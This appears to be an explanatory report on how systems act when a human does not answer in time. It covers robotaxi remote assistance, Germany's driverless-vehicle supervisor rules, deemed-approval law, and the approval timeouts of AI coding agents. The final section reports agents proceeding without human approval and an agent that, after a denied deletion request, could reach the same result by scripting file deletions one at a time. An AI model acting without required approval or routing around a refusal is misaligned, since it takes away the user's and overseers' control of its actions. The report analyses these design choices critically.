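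The designer has to weigh the risk of driving on to a safer place against the risk of staying put. Suppose a car standing in a fast lane has a one-in-1,000 chance per minute of being hit, and moving to the shoulder carries a one-in-2,000 chance of an equally bad collision. Moving is then better if the car would otherwise stand there for more than half a minute. Now suppose the car has just hit something, and there is a one-in-50 chance that a person is lying underneath. Moving would then be worse unless the car would otherwise stand in the lane for more than 20 minutes. Both calculations assume the shoulder is perfectly safe, which makes moving look better than it is. A single rule such as "always clear the lane" or "always stay put" will be wrong in one of these cases.

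When a traffic light is out, where the car waits for help matters as much as how long it waits. The car could pull over before the junction and ask from there, though it would arrive later. It could also ask earlier in its approach. At 25 mph, a request sent 200 meters before the junction gives the remote assistant about 18 seconds to reply before the car gets there. That would be enough on a normal day, but not when requests wait seven minutes in a queue.

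Waymo's remedy goes further and lets the car cross without an answer. The argument for this is that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the company doesn't say how many of those crossings a remote assistant had confirmed, or how often assistants told a car not to go. If they object once in 10,000 requests, asking them probably does more harm than good during a blackout. But assistants who object once in 100 requests would have stopped about 70 of 7,000 crossings made without asking.

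Police officers also directed traffic by hand at some of the dark junctions, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop may drive against their signals. A car should therefore not cross without remote help when someone is standing in the road directing traffic. The remote staff would have time to answer these requests because they would no longer be handling the routine ones.

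## Germany's driverless-vehicle law and the remote supervisor

Waymo decided when its cars should ask remote staff for help and what they should do while they wait, but in Germany legislators have made much of that decision for operators. A law of July 2021 opened public roads to Level 4 vehicles without a driver, and a 2022 ordinance added the details. In its bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the government justified national rules by the lack of harmonized international ones.

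### What the vehicle must do alone

The law added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act. The current text, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), confines these vehicles to an approved operating area, a set of public roads that the owner selects and the authorities approve. Within it, the vehicle has to drive and obey traffic law without anyone steering it or watching it constantly. It must also bring itself to a minimal-risk condition, which the Act defines as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on, if:

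- it reaches the limit of its abilities or the edge of the area
- a fault impairs its driving
- it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule
- the supervisor or a passenger deactivates it
- its radio link fails or someone gains unauthorized access to it

A vehicle that has lost its radio link can usually still drive, but nobody outside can deactivate it. The Act doesn't state how long a gap must last to count as a lost link. At 50 km/h, a vehicle needs about 22 seconds to get through a 300-meter underpass without reception. If its maker sets the limit at five seconds, the vehicle has to start looking for a stopping place while still in the underpass, whereas with a 30-second limit it would drive through normally. The longer limit seems better here, since passengers can still deactivate the vehicle themselves.

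The implementing ordinance, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), adds an emergency driving mode for defects. Once a defective vehicle has slowed down, it may travel to its stopping place only at walking pace. At 6 km/h, it takes a minute to reach a lay-by 100 meters away.

### The technical supervisor

The Act gives each vehicle a technical supervisor, a person who can release maneuvers for it or deactivate it but doesn't steer. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it has to propose a maneuver and send enough data for the supervisor to judge it. The supervisor must release the maneuver as soon as the data allow a judgment, provided the maneuver would not endanger traffic. For example, the software may be able to steer around a parked van, but if that means crossing a solid line, the supervisor has to release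 the maneuver first.

For other problems that the vehicle can't solve, the supervisor may specify a maneuver, which the vehicle carries out by itself. The vehicle must check the instruction and refuse it if following it would endanger people. The supervisor must also assess the vehicle's status reports, deactivate the vehicle without delay when it signals the need, and contact the passengers without delay once it has entered the minimal-risk condition.

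A Level 3 car requests help, waits for the driver, and then stops, whereas the vehicle in the ordinance's description of a release stops first and then gets help. The Act requires it to signal with sufficient time in reserve, so a maker could probably have it send the request while it is still approaching the obstacle. But the stop never depends on a reply, so the Act needs no equivalent of the UN's ten-second wait. Because the vehicle has already stopped, a late answer normally only delays it.

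### One request from a blocked lane

The following sequence, with invented times, shows how Wendling's example of a double-parked car would unfold in Germany. In this version, a delivery van blocks the lane of a driverless minibus, and a solid line separates that lane from oncoming traffic.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The minibus stops behind the van and turns on its hazard lights |
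| 0:05 | It proposes to pass the van by crossing the line, and sends camera images |
| 0:05 to 6:00 | The supervisor is busy with another vehicle and doesn't reply |
| 6:00 | The supervisor speaks to the passengers, checks why the minibus stopped and whether it had to, and records the result |
| 7:00 | The supervisor releases the maneuver |
| 7:05 | The minibus finds the oncoming lane clear and passes the van |

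The minibus does not proceed without the supervisor's release, however long the supervisor takes to respond. A late release is safe, even though it may be based on images that are seven minutes old, because the minibus checks the road again before it moves and would have to stay where it was if a cyclist were coming the other way. The supervisor's silence is still a breach of duty, because the passengers waited six minutes for a call they should have received at once.

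If the van drove off after two minutes, a human driver would continue. But under the ordinance, a vehicle without conventional driving controls may leave the minimal-risk condition only when the supervisor initiates it, so the minibus would stand on a clear road for another five minutes. The check before release applies to every such stop, even a trivial one. A sensible designer would therefore let the minibus wait behind the van for a while, as in any queue, before treating the lane as blocked.

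### When a late answer still does harm

If the vehicle has stopped somewhere unsafe, a late answer can do more than cause a delay. Under the ordinance, someone must immediately remove a stopped vehicle from the road if it endangers traffic, and the supervisor investigates afterwards from the stored data. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry's association, calls for a workable interpretation of the removal duty in line with the rules for conventional vehicles. The comparison is weak, because a conventional car usually has someone on board who can put out a warning triangle or help push it aside.

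A defect takes longer to deal with than a blocked lane. The supervisor may not send the vehicle on its way, because a person has to drive it manually until someone has fixed the defect. The ordinance allows manual driving from a seat in the vehicle or, at walking pace, by remote control from no more than six meters away, so someone has to travel to the vehicle. If the nearest qualified person is 15 kilometers away and averages 30 km/h through the city, the vehicle will stand for half an hour, even if the supervisor answered within seconds.

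If a mobile network goes down, a whole fleet may stop at once with nobody able to release it, as may have happened in Wuhan. If 500 vehicles were waiting when the network returned, and 20 supervisors each needed two minutes to check and release a vehicle, the last one would move off after 50 minutes. Even though every vehicle had followed the law, traffic would be disrupted much as it was during the San Francisco power cut.

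Neither the Act nor the ordinance limits how many vehicles one person may supervise. The owner has to show that the supervisor can deactivate the vehicle and release maneuvers in the operating area at all times, and the authority must withdraw its approval if this stops being true. As written, the standard is demanding, but when the authority assesses whether the operating area is suitable, it ignores unforeseeable events such as those caused by force majeure. An operator could argue that a citywide blackout is unforeseeable, although the blackout in San Francisco has made that harder to argue.

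The worst case is when the vehicle never requests help. The law relies on the vehicle to detect its own limits and does not require anyone to watch it constantly. The Waymo cars that drove between the cones into closed lanes had not detected a reason to stop. Under the German law, a supervisor might have learned of such a mistake only afterwards.

### Qualifications and records

A supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. They also need training from the vehicle's manufacturer and a driving license for that class of vehicle, and they must not have more than three penalty points for traffic offenses.

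With the owner's consent, supervisors can delegate work to people with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. These helpers train with the manufacturer at least once a year and take a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. This should make large control rooms affordable, since few companies could fill every shift with engineers. The requirements cover knowledge and character, but none sets a standard for how quickly a person should respond or how many requests they can handle in an hour.

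The owner must store 13 kinds of data, including position, speed, the quality of the radio connection, external commands, and the times at which the supervisor released maneuvers. The vehicle records them when the supervisor intervenes, in accidents and near misses, after unplanned lane changes or swerves, and when something disrupts operation. The Act lists the times of releases but doesn't expressly list the times of requests. An investigator can probably calculate the wait from the time the vehicle stopped, but an unanswered proposal has no release time. Adding the time of each request would be easy and would give regulators the response times that Waymo has not published.

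The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) can collect the data to monitor safety and may pass anonymous data to universities for research. People with claims from an accident can also demand the relevant records from the owner.

### Who is liable

*Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains how liability works. Suppose the minibus stops in a fast lane, the supervisor ignores it for 20 minutes, and a motorcyclist runs into it.

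The owner is liable for injuries and damage that the vehicle causes in operation, whether or not anyone was at fault. Force majeure is an exception, but technical defects don't normally qualify. The motorcyclist can claim directly from the owner's insurer, but might receive less if they were careless. For automated vehicles, the Act doubles the liability limit for personal injury to €10 million.

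The supervisor is liable only for negligent or intentional breaches of duty. The law presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, but it makes no such presumption against a supervisor. The motorcyclist would therefore have to show that the supervisor should have acted sooner, which is difficult because the law sets no response time.

The manufacturer is liable if the vehicle had a defect, such as software that chose an unreasonable place to stop. In practice, the insurer pays first, then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer. These attempts often fail because software faults are hard to prove and outsiders have limited access to the data. A new EU directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof for injured people in technically complex cases.

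The arrangement protects victims well, since they don't need to know who made the mistake. But it gives the supervisor a weaker reason to answer quickly than a driver has. The owner has a stronger reason than the supervisor, because the owner's insurance pays in any case, and also decides how many people work in the control room.

### People who must answer while the vehicle is moving

Level 3 drivers have stricter duties under sections 1a and 1b of the Act. A person who switches the system on is still legally the driver. They may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must stay alert enough to notice a request. They must take over without delay when the system requests it, or even without a request if obvious circumstances, such as thick snow settling on the road, show that the conditions for using the system no longer exist.

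The German word for "without delay", *unverzüglich*, means without culpable delay, so it sets no fixed time limit. Taking six seconds to put down a phone and check the mirrors may be acceptable, but finishing a message first is not. Courts have to judge each case, and the car's record of when it asked the driver to take over should help them.

A separate ordinance of July 2025 permits remote driving, in which a person outside the vehicle controls it. Unlike a vehicle under technical supervision, a remotely driven vehicle may depend on that person moment to moment. At 50 km/h, it travels seven meters during a half-second video delay. If the remote driver faints, the danger is the same as when a driver faints at the wheel, unless the vehicle can detect the problem and stop by itself. A technical supervisor's fainting would mainly leave stationary vehicles in a queue.

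Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines more clearly when a person inside the car becomes responsible for driving. The person who could take control, called the "user-in-charge", is protected from prosecution for how the car drives itself. When the car issues a takeover request, a transition period begins, and the protection ends when that period does or when the person takes control, whichever comes first. After that, they are legally responsible as a driver, even if they haven't touched the controls.

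Suppose the user has ten seconds to take over and the car causes a collision after seven, while the user is still putting a book away. In Britain, the user could not normally be prosecuted for the way the car was driving. In Germany, a court might ask whether a careful driver would have taken over by then. If the collision happens after twelve seconds, during the car's automatic stop, the British user no longer has that protection. This is harsh on someone who has collapsed, though the general criminal law can excuse a person who lost consciousness without warning.

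The British Act doesn't set one transition period for every car, so much depends on the period regulators accept for each system. It also leaves compensation to other rules, which make the insurer pay for accidents caused by a self-driving car. For vehicles with no user-in-charge, it provides for licensed operators who must deal with problems during a journey. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. The British approach is better for drivers because they can know in advance when they become responsible.

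### Few vehicles so far

Germany's law has had little practical use. The KBA told parliament's research service that on 27 April 2026, almost five years after the law passed, no vehicle in the country had a Level 4 operating permit. Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz were aiming to launch robotaxis for business customers in 2026. In September, *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026) still discussed when robotaxis would come to Germany, although the law already allows them in principle. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Revolution im Nahverkehr* reports a successful test drive by a self-driving minibus in Berlin in June and gives 2028 as the earliest date for regular use.

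BMW announced in early 2026 that it would drop its Level 3 system from the 7 Series, as Mercedes-Benz had done with the S-Class. The option had added about €6,000 to the price, and BMW cited high costs and weak demand.

The manufacturer needs an operating permit from the KBA or an EU type approval, the owner needs approval for the operating area, and then each vehicle needs registration. The EU route limits Level 4 vehicles to small series of up to 1,500 a year. Once in service, a vehicle needs a check every day, a full inspection every 90 days and an official roadworthiness test every six months. The daily check starts with a test drive, which Bitkom considers unnecessary because modern systems diagnose themselves. Ten-minute drives for a fleet of 500 vehicles would take 83 hours a day. Self-diagnosis could probably replace most of this work, although it would miss any fault the software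 can't recognize.

According to the studies and companies that the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages reviewed, the biggest obstacle is the lack of harmonized international rules, which also led Germany to write its own law. A manufacturer that meets the German requirements can't count on being able to sell the same vehicle elsewhere. The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 may help harmonize the rules for the vehicle itself, but not yet those for its remote supervision.

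Companies can also run trials under a separate permit, usually for up to four years at first. During a trial of a driverless system, a technical supervisor must be on site and monitor the vehicle constantly. This is sensible while the software is immature, but German trials therefore provide almost no evidence of how quickly a supervisor in a distant control room would answer.

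## Laws that treat silence as approval

German law makes a driverless minibus wait for its supervisor, however long the answer takes, but it sometimes lets people build a house without an answer from the authority. In North Rhine-Westphalia, if the building office has not decided on a simple project within six weeks of receiving a complete file, the owner has a permit, even though nobody has checked the plans. Lawyers call this deemed approval. An authority's delay would otherwise harm mainly the applicant, who can't make the authority work faster. Deemed approval may instead harm neighbors or the public, if the authority would have refused the project.

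### Starting the clock

The European Union's Services Directive, *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), covers permits that businesses need to offer services such as car rental or travel bookings. Under Article 13, the authority must set a reasonable period for making its decision and publish the length of that period in advance. The period starts once the applicant has submitted all the documents. The authority may extend it once if the case is complex, but must explain the extension before the original period ends. If the authority hasn't responded when time runs out, the applicant has the permit. The authority must state this rule when it acknowledges the application.

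Financial services, transport, healthcare and gambling are among the exemptions. For other services, a country may choose a different rule if the public interest or the legitimate interests of third parties require it. It can treat silence as refusal, provided the applicant can challenge the refusal in court. The applicant has no permit either way, but treating silence as refusal gives them a decision to appeal against.

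The directive lets countries revoke a permit when its holder no longer meets the conditions. It does not cover holders who never met them, which is the more likely problem when nobody has read the application. National law governs those cases.

Germany added section 42a to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2008 to implement the directive. The German states' own procedure acts should match the federal wording, according to Bundesregierung's *Kabinettsentwurf VwVfG* (2023). Bavaria's version, in Gesetze Bayern's *BayVwVfG*, applies only where another law orders deemed approval and the application is specific enough. The default period is three months from when the complete documents arrive, with one reasonable extension for difficult cases. Austria's services act has much the same rule, according to JUSLINE's *§ 12 DLG Verfahren zur Erteilung einer Genehmigung*.

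A silent approval in Germany has the same legal force as a written one and can be withdrawn under the same rules. The authority can withdraw an unlawful approval, normally within a year of learning the facts that justify withdrawal, but may have to compensate an owner who relied on it.

### Six weeks in Münster

Stadt Münster's *Informationsblatt zur Genehmigungsfiktion* (2026) explains how the six-week building rule works. The period starts the day after the last required document or opinion arrives. If another body doesn't deliver its opinion, the period starts when that body's deadline passes. For example, if the last opinion arrives on 1 June, the six weeks end on 13 July. If the office asks for a corrected drawing on 22 June and receives it on 6 July, the period pauses for those two weeks and ends on 27 July.

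The owner still can't start building on 28 July, because they first need a certificate from the building office confirming that the permit exists. The office can therefore hold up the project by not responding about the certificate either. The certificate also goes to neighbors who objected or whose rights the project may affect, and they can challenge the permit in court. If the project turns out to be unlawful, the office can withdraw the permit, stop the work or ban the use of the finished building.

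A permit granted by silence covers only what the owner applied for. If a house would stand too close to the boundary and the architect forgot to request an exception, the permit does not include one, and the owner might not be allowed to start building. Owners who want their application checked before they get a permit can waive the six-week rule. This seems wise for an expensive building, because a lender might worry about a permit that the city can still withdraw.

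It can also be hard to tell what a silent approval contains, since no official has written it. In one case, a company that had permission for two wind turbines applied to change the model. The authority missed its deadline and certified the silent approval. The two sides then went to court over what the certificate covered, and in March 2026 the highest court, the Federal Administrative Court, rejected both sides' appeals (Omnilex, 2026).

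### Germany's plan to make it the rule

Germany now plans to reverse the default in section 42a. According to the law firm Noerr's summary, *Federal modernisation agenda* (2026), the federal and state governments agreed in December 2025 that silence should count as approval after three months unless a specific law provides otherwise. They want the legislation by the end of 2027. In suitable cases, the three months would start when the application arrives, even if it is incomplete.

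*Eil +++ Koalition führt Genehmigungsfiktion ein* (2026) reported in July that the governing parties had settled on a four-month period, but the interior ministry's November draft returned to three months. *BMI plant* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that the ministry expects savings of €226 million and that the cabinet was due to consider the draft on 2 December. Experts quoted by the Stuttgarter Zeitung (2026) warn that the change could lengthen procedures.

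France made a similar reversal in 2013, and its government then issued dozens of decrees listing exceptions. If Germany does the same, the number of exceptions will matter more than whether the deadline is three or four months.

### California removes the last warning

California's Permit Streamlining Act applies to building and development projects. If an agency neither approves nor rejects a project in time, its failure to act counts as approval, according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 65956*. Counsel Stack's *California § 65950* gives the time limits:

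| Project | Time to decide | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|
| Most projects that need a full environmental report | 180 days | The agency certifies the report |
| Housing that needs a full report | 90 days | The agency certifies the report |
| Project that needs only a short environmental finding, or none | 60 days | The agency adopts the finding or exempts the project |
| Project the agency only checks against fixed rules | 60 days | The agency receives a complete application |
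| Certain housing on infill sites, exempt from environmental review | 30 days | Consultation with tribes, or another legal time limit, ends |

The applicant and the agency can agree in writing to extend any of these limits.

Until 2025, an agency's silence led to a project's approval only if the public had received the notice required by law, according to the old text published by Sierra County. If the agency hadn't given notice, the applicant could do so, and the agency then had 60 more days to decide. *Reducing Red Tape* (2025), by Cox Castle, a law firm that advises developers, calls this route uncertain, cumbersome and rarely used. In June 2025, a law known as AB 130 abolished it and made approval automatic.

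The firm doubts that this will help every developer. When a project needs an environmental report, the agency usually certifies the report and decides on the project at the same meeting. The 90 days then start only when the agency is already making its decision, and it can spend years on the report before that. The new rule is most useful for infill housing and for projects that the agency checks against fixed rules, because the agency has less control over when the clock starts in those cases.

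Ending the warning means neighbors may not learn of a project until it already has its permit. The agency is still legally required to notify them, but if it has forgotten the application, it will probably forget the notice too. California's Supreme Court held in 1979 that property owners are entitled to notice and a hearing if a development substantially affects their property, so courts may have to decide whether an approval without either is valid.

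Near the coast, a permit approved through silence may still be open to appeal. Huckelbridge (2025), in *AB 130 and Coastal Commission Appeals When Projects Are Deemed Approved*, reminded cities and counties that they must still report such permits to the state's Coastal Commission if the law allows an appeal. The commission then opens an appeal period, and the streamlining deadlines do not apply to its decision. Away from the coast, the act contains no special procedure for revoking these permits, and California courts generally protect owners who have done substantial work in good faith under a valid permit.

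### Drug trials and mergers

In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must first file an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. It can do so if participants would face an unreasonable risk, or if the file contains too little information to judge the risk. Unlike in Münster, an incomplete file doesn't stop the clock by itself, so someone at the FDA has to object to prevent the trial from going ahead.

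Once the FDA has put a trial on hold, its silence no longer counts as approval. The company must wait until the FDA tells it that the trial may go ahead, even if the agency takes longer than the 30 days it has to answer the company's response to the hold. It is sensible to treat silence differently at this stage, since the agency has by then identified a specific danger. The FDA can also put a hold on a trial that is already running, although this doesn't help anyone the drug has already injured.

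Even if the FDA stays silent, a trial can't begin until an ethics committee has expressly approved it. The 30-day rule doesn't apply to some trials, such as those that enroll emergency patients who can't consent, for example after a cardiac arrest. Researchers need written permission from the FDA for these trials.

Companies planning a large merger must notify the US antitrust agencies and usually wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash offer to shareholders. If an agency asks for more information within that time, the wait normally lasts until 30 days after the companies have supplied it. Once the period ends, they may complete the merger even though neither agency has approved it. The government can still sue years later, but mergers become harder to undo with time. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, both of which had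 gone through this review. The agency lost at trial in 2025, and by then the businesses would have been very hard to separate.

European Union law treats a merger as approved if the European Commission misses its deadline to decide, normally 25 working days for a first review.

### Where silence is not consent

In private law, silence usually does not count as acceptance. In the English case *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), a man offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that he would consider it his if he heard nothing more. The nephew wanted to sell but never replied, and the court found no contract. If silence counted as acceptance, anyone could make strangers do the work of refusing unwanted offers.

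Silence counts as approval mostly when the silent person had good reason to speak up. Under American contract law, someone who lets a gardener work week after week, knowing that the gardener expects payment, may have agreed to pay by saying nothing. Earlier dealings between the same parties can have the same effect. In Germany, some merchants who receive an order from a regular business partner must refuse it promptly or carry it out. But German law treats silence as refusal in some cases, such as when someone signs a contract on another person's behalf without authority. If the other party asks the person represented to confirm the contract and gets no answer within two weeks, confirmation is considered refused.

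Banks have tried to change the general rule by contract. Postbank's terms treated customers as having agreed to changes if they did not object within two months. Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck the clauses down in 2021, even though customers had received notice and could have objected, because the clauses let the bank rewrite almost any part of the contract this way.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent to the use of personal data requires a statement or a clear affirmative act. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Someone who leaves a ticked box alone, for example, may never have seen it. People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. However, consent is only one of several legal grounds for using data. A company that relies on its "legitimate interests" can start without an answer, though in some cases it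 must stop if the person objects.

### What deadlines do to decisions

The best-known evidence on regulatory deadlines comes from drug approvals. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees in return for target review dates, at first 12 months for an ordinary application and six for a priority one. A drug is not automatically approved if the FDA misses the date, so the evidence concerns deadline pressure rather than automatic approval.

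*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals clustered in the weeks before review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious type of warning. The estimates are imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn, and the 95 percent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

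FDA staff disputed the data, saying that the researchers had misclassified some drugs and that the agency's own records did not show a significant difference. The researchers corrected errors but said the pattern remained. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published a further analysis that again linked approvals just before the deadline with more safety problems. They suggested that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review. Another explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and are also more likely to cause trouble later. It is well established that approvals bunch up before the deadline, but the size of the harm remains uncertain.

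Research on American patents supports the idea that examiners approve more when they have less time. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed patent examiners through promotions that cut the time they had for each application. Once promoted, examiners searched less thoroughly and granted more patents, and the additional patents tended to be weaker. This comparison is more convincing than the one between drugs because it follows the same examiners over time, although promotion may change more than the time they have for each application.

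Evidence on deemed approval is scarce. Authorities can meet a deadline through refusals, waivers and requests for documents instead of working faster, so a fair study would have to count these as well as the days until a permit is issued.

### How authorities avoid a silent approval

Münster's permit office openly says that it formally refuses a project that has a flaw if too little time remains to correct it, unless the applicant has waived the six-week rule. An applicant who would otherwise have received a lawful permit in week eight may therefore have to waive the deadline or start again. Merger review has a friendlier version, in which the buyer gives the agency another 30 days by withdrawing and refiling its notification. The buyer prefers this to a long investigation.

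An authority can also declare the file incomplete, but California limits this tactic. *Portions of the Permit Streamlining Act* (2026), a fact sheet from the state housing department (HCD), explains that a city has 30 days to list what is missing, or the file counts as complete. The city may ask only for items on its published checklist, and later reviews can't add new ones. The department told Berkeley in 2023 that the 30 days include weekends, holidays and days when city hall is closed. A project that a city only had to check against fixed rules would probably have its permit within about 90 days if the city never replied.

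Bavaria has a similar safeguard. Landratsamt Altötting's *Infoblatt Genehmigungsfiktion* says that the three-month period also runs if the building office has not asked for missing documents. Extensions can also cause disputes. In a Bavarian case published by Gesetze Bayern (2024), an owner argued that the city had extended its deadline too late, so he already had approval when the refusal came. An authority that extends a deadline should be able to prove when its letter arrived.

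Reviewers are sometimes right to declare an application incomplete. From 1938 to 1962, a company in the United States could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, the agency received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the evidence inadequate, and each time the company had to resubmit and the 60 days began again. She was still asking questions in November 1961, when doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects. The next year, Congress required express approval for new drugs. A rule like California's, which bars questions that the first review didn't raise, would have left Kelsey much less able to delay the drug.

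### When silence is an acceptable answer

Deemed approval works best when a wrong approval does limited harm and the authority can still correct it. A travel agency permit granted through silence meets both conditions, because the authority can close the agency later and customers will probably have lost only money. A mistaken building approval is harder to correct once the house is built, and an injury from a drug may be permanent.

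Suppose that one in ten applications deserves refusal, and that further delay costs a lawful applicant €20,000. If a wrong approval does less than €180,000 of harm, approving every overdue application is better than leaving them all waiting. But offices tend to finish the easy applications first, so a larger share of the overdue ones probably deserves refusal. If that share is one in three, the limit falls to €40,000. A legislator who estimates the risk from all applications will therefore make the rule too generous.

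The authority must also have had a real chance to object. In October 2023, a ransomware attack on an IT provider disrupted more than 70 municipalities, mostly in North Rhine-Westphalia, some of them for months. If the state's six-week building rule had existed then, many complete applications could have become permits while officials were unable to open the files. Section 42a allows an extension only if the application itself is difficult, so a computer outage at the office would not justify one. When the pandemic caused a similar problem in March 2020, France suspended such deadlines.

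## Software agents waiting for a human answer

Lawmakers usually spell out in detail when an authority's silence counts as approval. A programmer can give a software agent the same rule with one line of settings, and some makers of coding agents have made it the default. In these agents, a language model works through a task by itself, for instance by running commands and editing files. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its agent turns to a user either to get permission for an action, such as deleting files, or to learn what the user wants, such as which database a new project should use. If the user doesn't answer, the agent can still guess what the user wants, but it can't take a step that needs permission.

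### How an approval pause works

Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* is a sample program from a company whose software runs long jobs. In its example, a user asks an agent to delete all the test data from a live database. The pause works like this:

1. The language model proposes the deletion, and the program classes it as risky.
2. The program saves the state of the job and notifies a reviewer, with an identifier for this particular request.
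3. A timer starts, which runs for five minutes unless the developer changes it.
4. The program accepts an answer only if it carries the identifier of the request that is still open.
5. If the reviewer approves, the program carries out the action. After a rejection or a timeout, the job ends without it.

The saved state and the timer survive a crash, and the waiting job uses no computing power, so a reviewer could take days without the agent losing its place. A similar service in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* can wait for months or longer. In one of its designs, the agent writes a short program that calls several tools and pauses just before a call that needs approval. After approval, the program runs again from the beginning, but the service supplies the recorded results of the calls it already completed, so an email sent before the pause isn't sent twice.

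Simpler agents wait inside a running process. Anthropic's developer toolkit lets a request stay open indefinitely, but only while the process keeps running, so the toolkit also lets the process exit and resume later from a saved session. A badly built pause can also look like a crash. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, warns about agents whose wait for a reviewer blocks the system's regular health check. The system ends such a session after 15 minutes.

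### What happens when time runs out

If the agent keeps waiting, nothing happens without approval, but the whole job may stall. AWS lists approval steps without a timeout as a common mistake, but its own workflow service waits until the job reaches a one-year limit unless the developer sets a shorter one. AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* gives an example with a ten-minute limit.

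Many designs treat silence as a refusal and stop. El Bruno, a blogger, teaches Microsoft's Agent Framework in a live coding series. In September 2026 he wrote a sample program after a viewer asked what happens if the user doesn't answer. In the sample, an agent asks for permission to make a simulated share purchase. The program gives the user five attempts of five seconds each, then denies the purchase. The denial applies to every later request under the same prompt, so the model can't get a different result by asking again. El Bruno chose the short times for a live demonstration and advises developers to set their own in real applications.

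Denying a request on timeout works only if the programmer handles the timeout correctly. One of Cloudflare's examples waits up to seven days for someone to approve an expense, then processes it without checking that an approval exists. A second example does check, and raises an error if there is no approval. If the waiting function returns an empty result on timeout, as that check implies, the first program would process an expense that nobody approved. Copes reports in *Workflow steps and waits* that the function itself raises an error on timeout, which would stop the job. Developers should test this case, because a program without the check could treat a timeout as an approval.

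A third option is to deny the request and let the agent try something else. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, copied on jaan.to, applications had 60 seconds to return an answer. After that, Claude treated the request as denied and tried a different approach. This keeps the work moving. It is harmless if the agent switches to a copy of the data, but dangerous if the agent gets the same result another way, such as by writing a script that deletes files one at a time after its request to delete them went unanswered.

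The agent also needs to know whether the user refused or simply didn't reply, since a refusal calls for a new plan, while a missing reply leaves the question open. The code editor Cursor has failed to make this distinction in two situations. According to a reply in the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a request to switch working modes expires after 15 seconds, and if the user is in another window at that moment, the agent receives a rejection. According to a reply in *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, when a clarifying question times out, the agent receives a "skip" and proceeds. The message "no answer yet" would be more accurate in both cases.

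The program can also pass the request to a second person. In Cloudflare's example, it sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24. Counting only working hours would be better, because a request sent at 5 p.m. on a Friday otherwise triggers a reminder at 9 p.m. and an alert on Saturday afternoon. The schedule can also conflict with the timeout. Cloudflare's *Events and parameters* gives a default wait of 24 hours, adjustable from one second to 365 days, so by default the job would time out just as the manager was alerted.

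Finally, the agent can proceed without an answer. Google's coding agent Jules writes a plan before it starts work. If the user has navigated away, the plan is approved automatically when a timer runs out, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. Google later added a second agent that critiques any plan that doesn't need human approval. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that this reduced task failures by 9.5 percent. If 20 in 100 tasks had failed before, about 18 would fail now. The gain is useful but modest, and the second agent has no more information about what the user wanted than the first.

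The table shows what happens if nobody answers and nobody has changed the settings.

| Product and type of request | Wait | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal's sample, risky action | 5 minutes | The job ends without the action |
| Cloudflare Workflows, any awaited event | 24 hours | An error, which the developer's code has to handle |
| AWS Step Functions, callback | Up to one year | The job reaches its time limit |
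| El Bruno's sample, simulated purchase | 25 seconds | Denied for the rest of the prompt |
| Anthropic's toolkit, permission or question | No limit | The agent stays paused |
| Claude Code, multiple-choice question | No limit since July 2026 | The question stays open |
| OpenAI's Codex, question with a timer (July 2026) | 60 seconds | Codex selects an answer |
| Cursor, switch of working mode | 15 seconds | The agent may receive a rejection |
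| Google's Jules, plan | Set by a timer | The plan goes ahead |

The longest of these time limits is about two million times as long as the shortest. Someone who replied after 47 minutes, the median reply time for email, would be too late for four of them.

### When Claude Code stopped waiting

In early July 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began answering its own multiple-choice questions if the user didn't reply within 60 seconds. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes how the agent picked an option and started work three times while the developer was still thinking.

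Thariq, the Anthropic employee who made the change, explained on the forum Hacker News that questions had started to block long jobs unexpectedly. He apologized and said the feature should have been optional. He also said he had never really intended the questions as a safety check, although some users had come to rely on them as one. By the time he wrote, Anthropic had turned the timer off by default. According to *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* by Tsukuboshi (2026), users can still choose a limit such as one, five or ten minutes, after which the agent takes whichever option is selected on the screen. The setting works only in a user's personal configuration, so a shared project can't impose it on a whole team.

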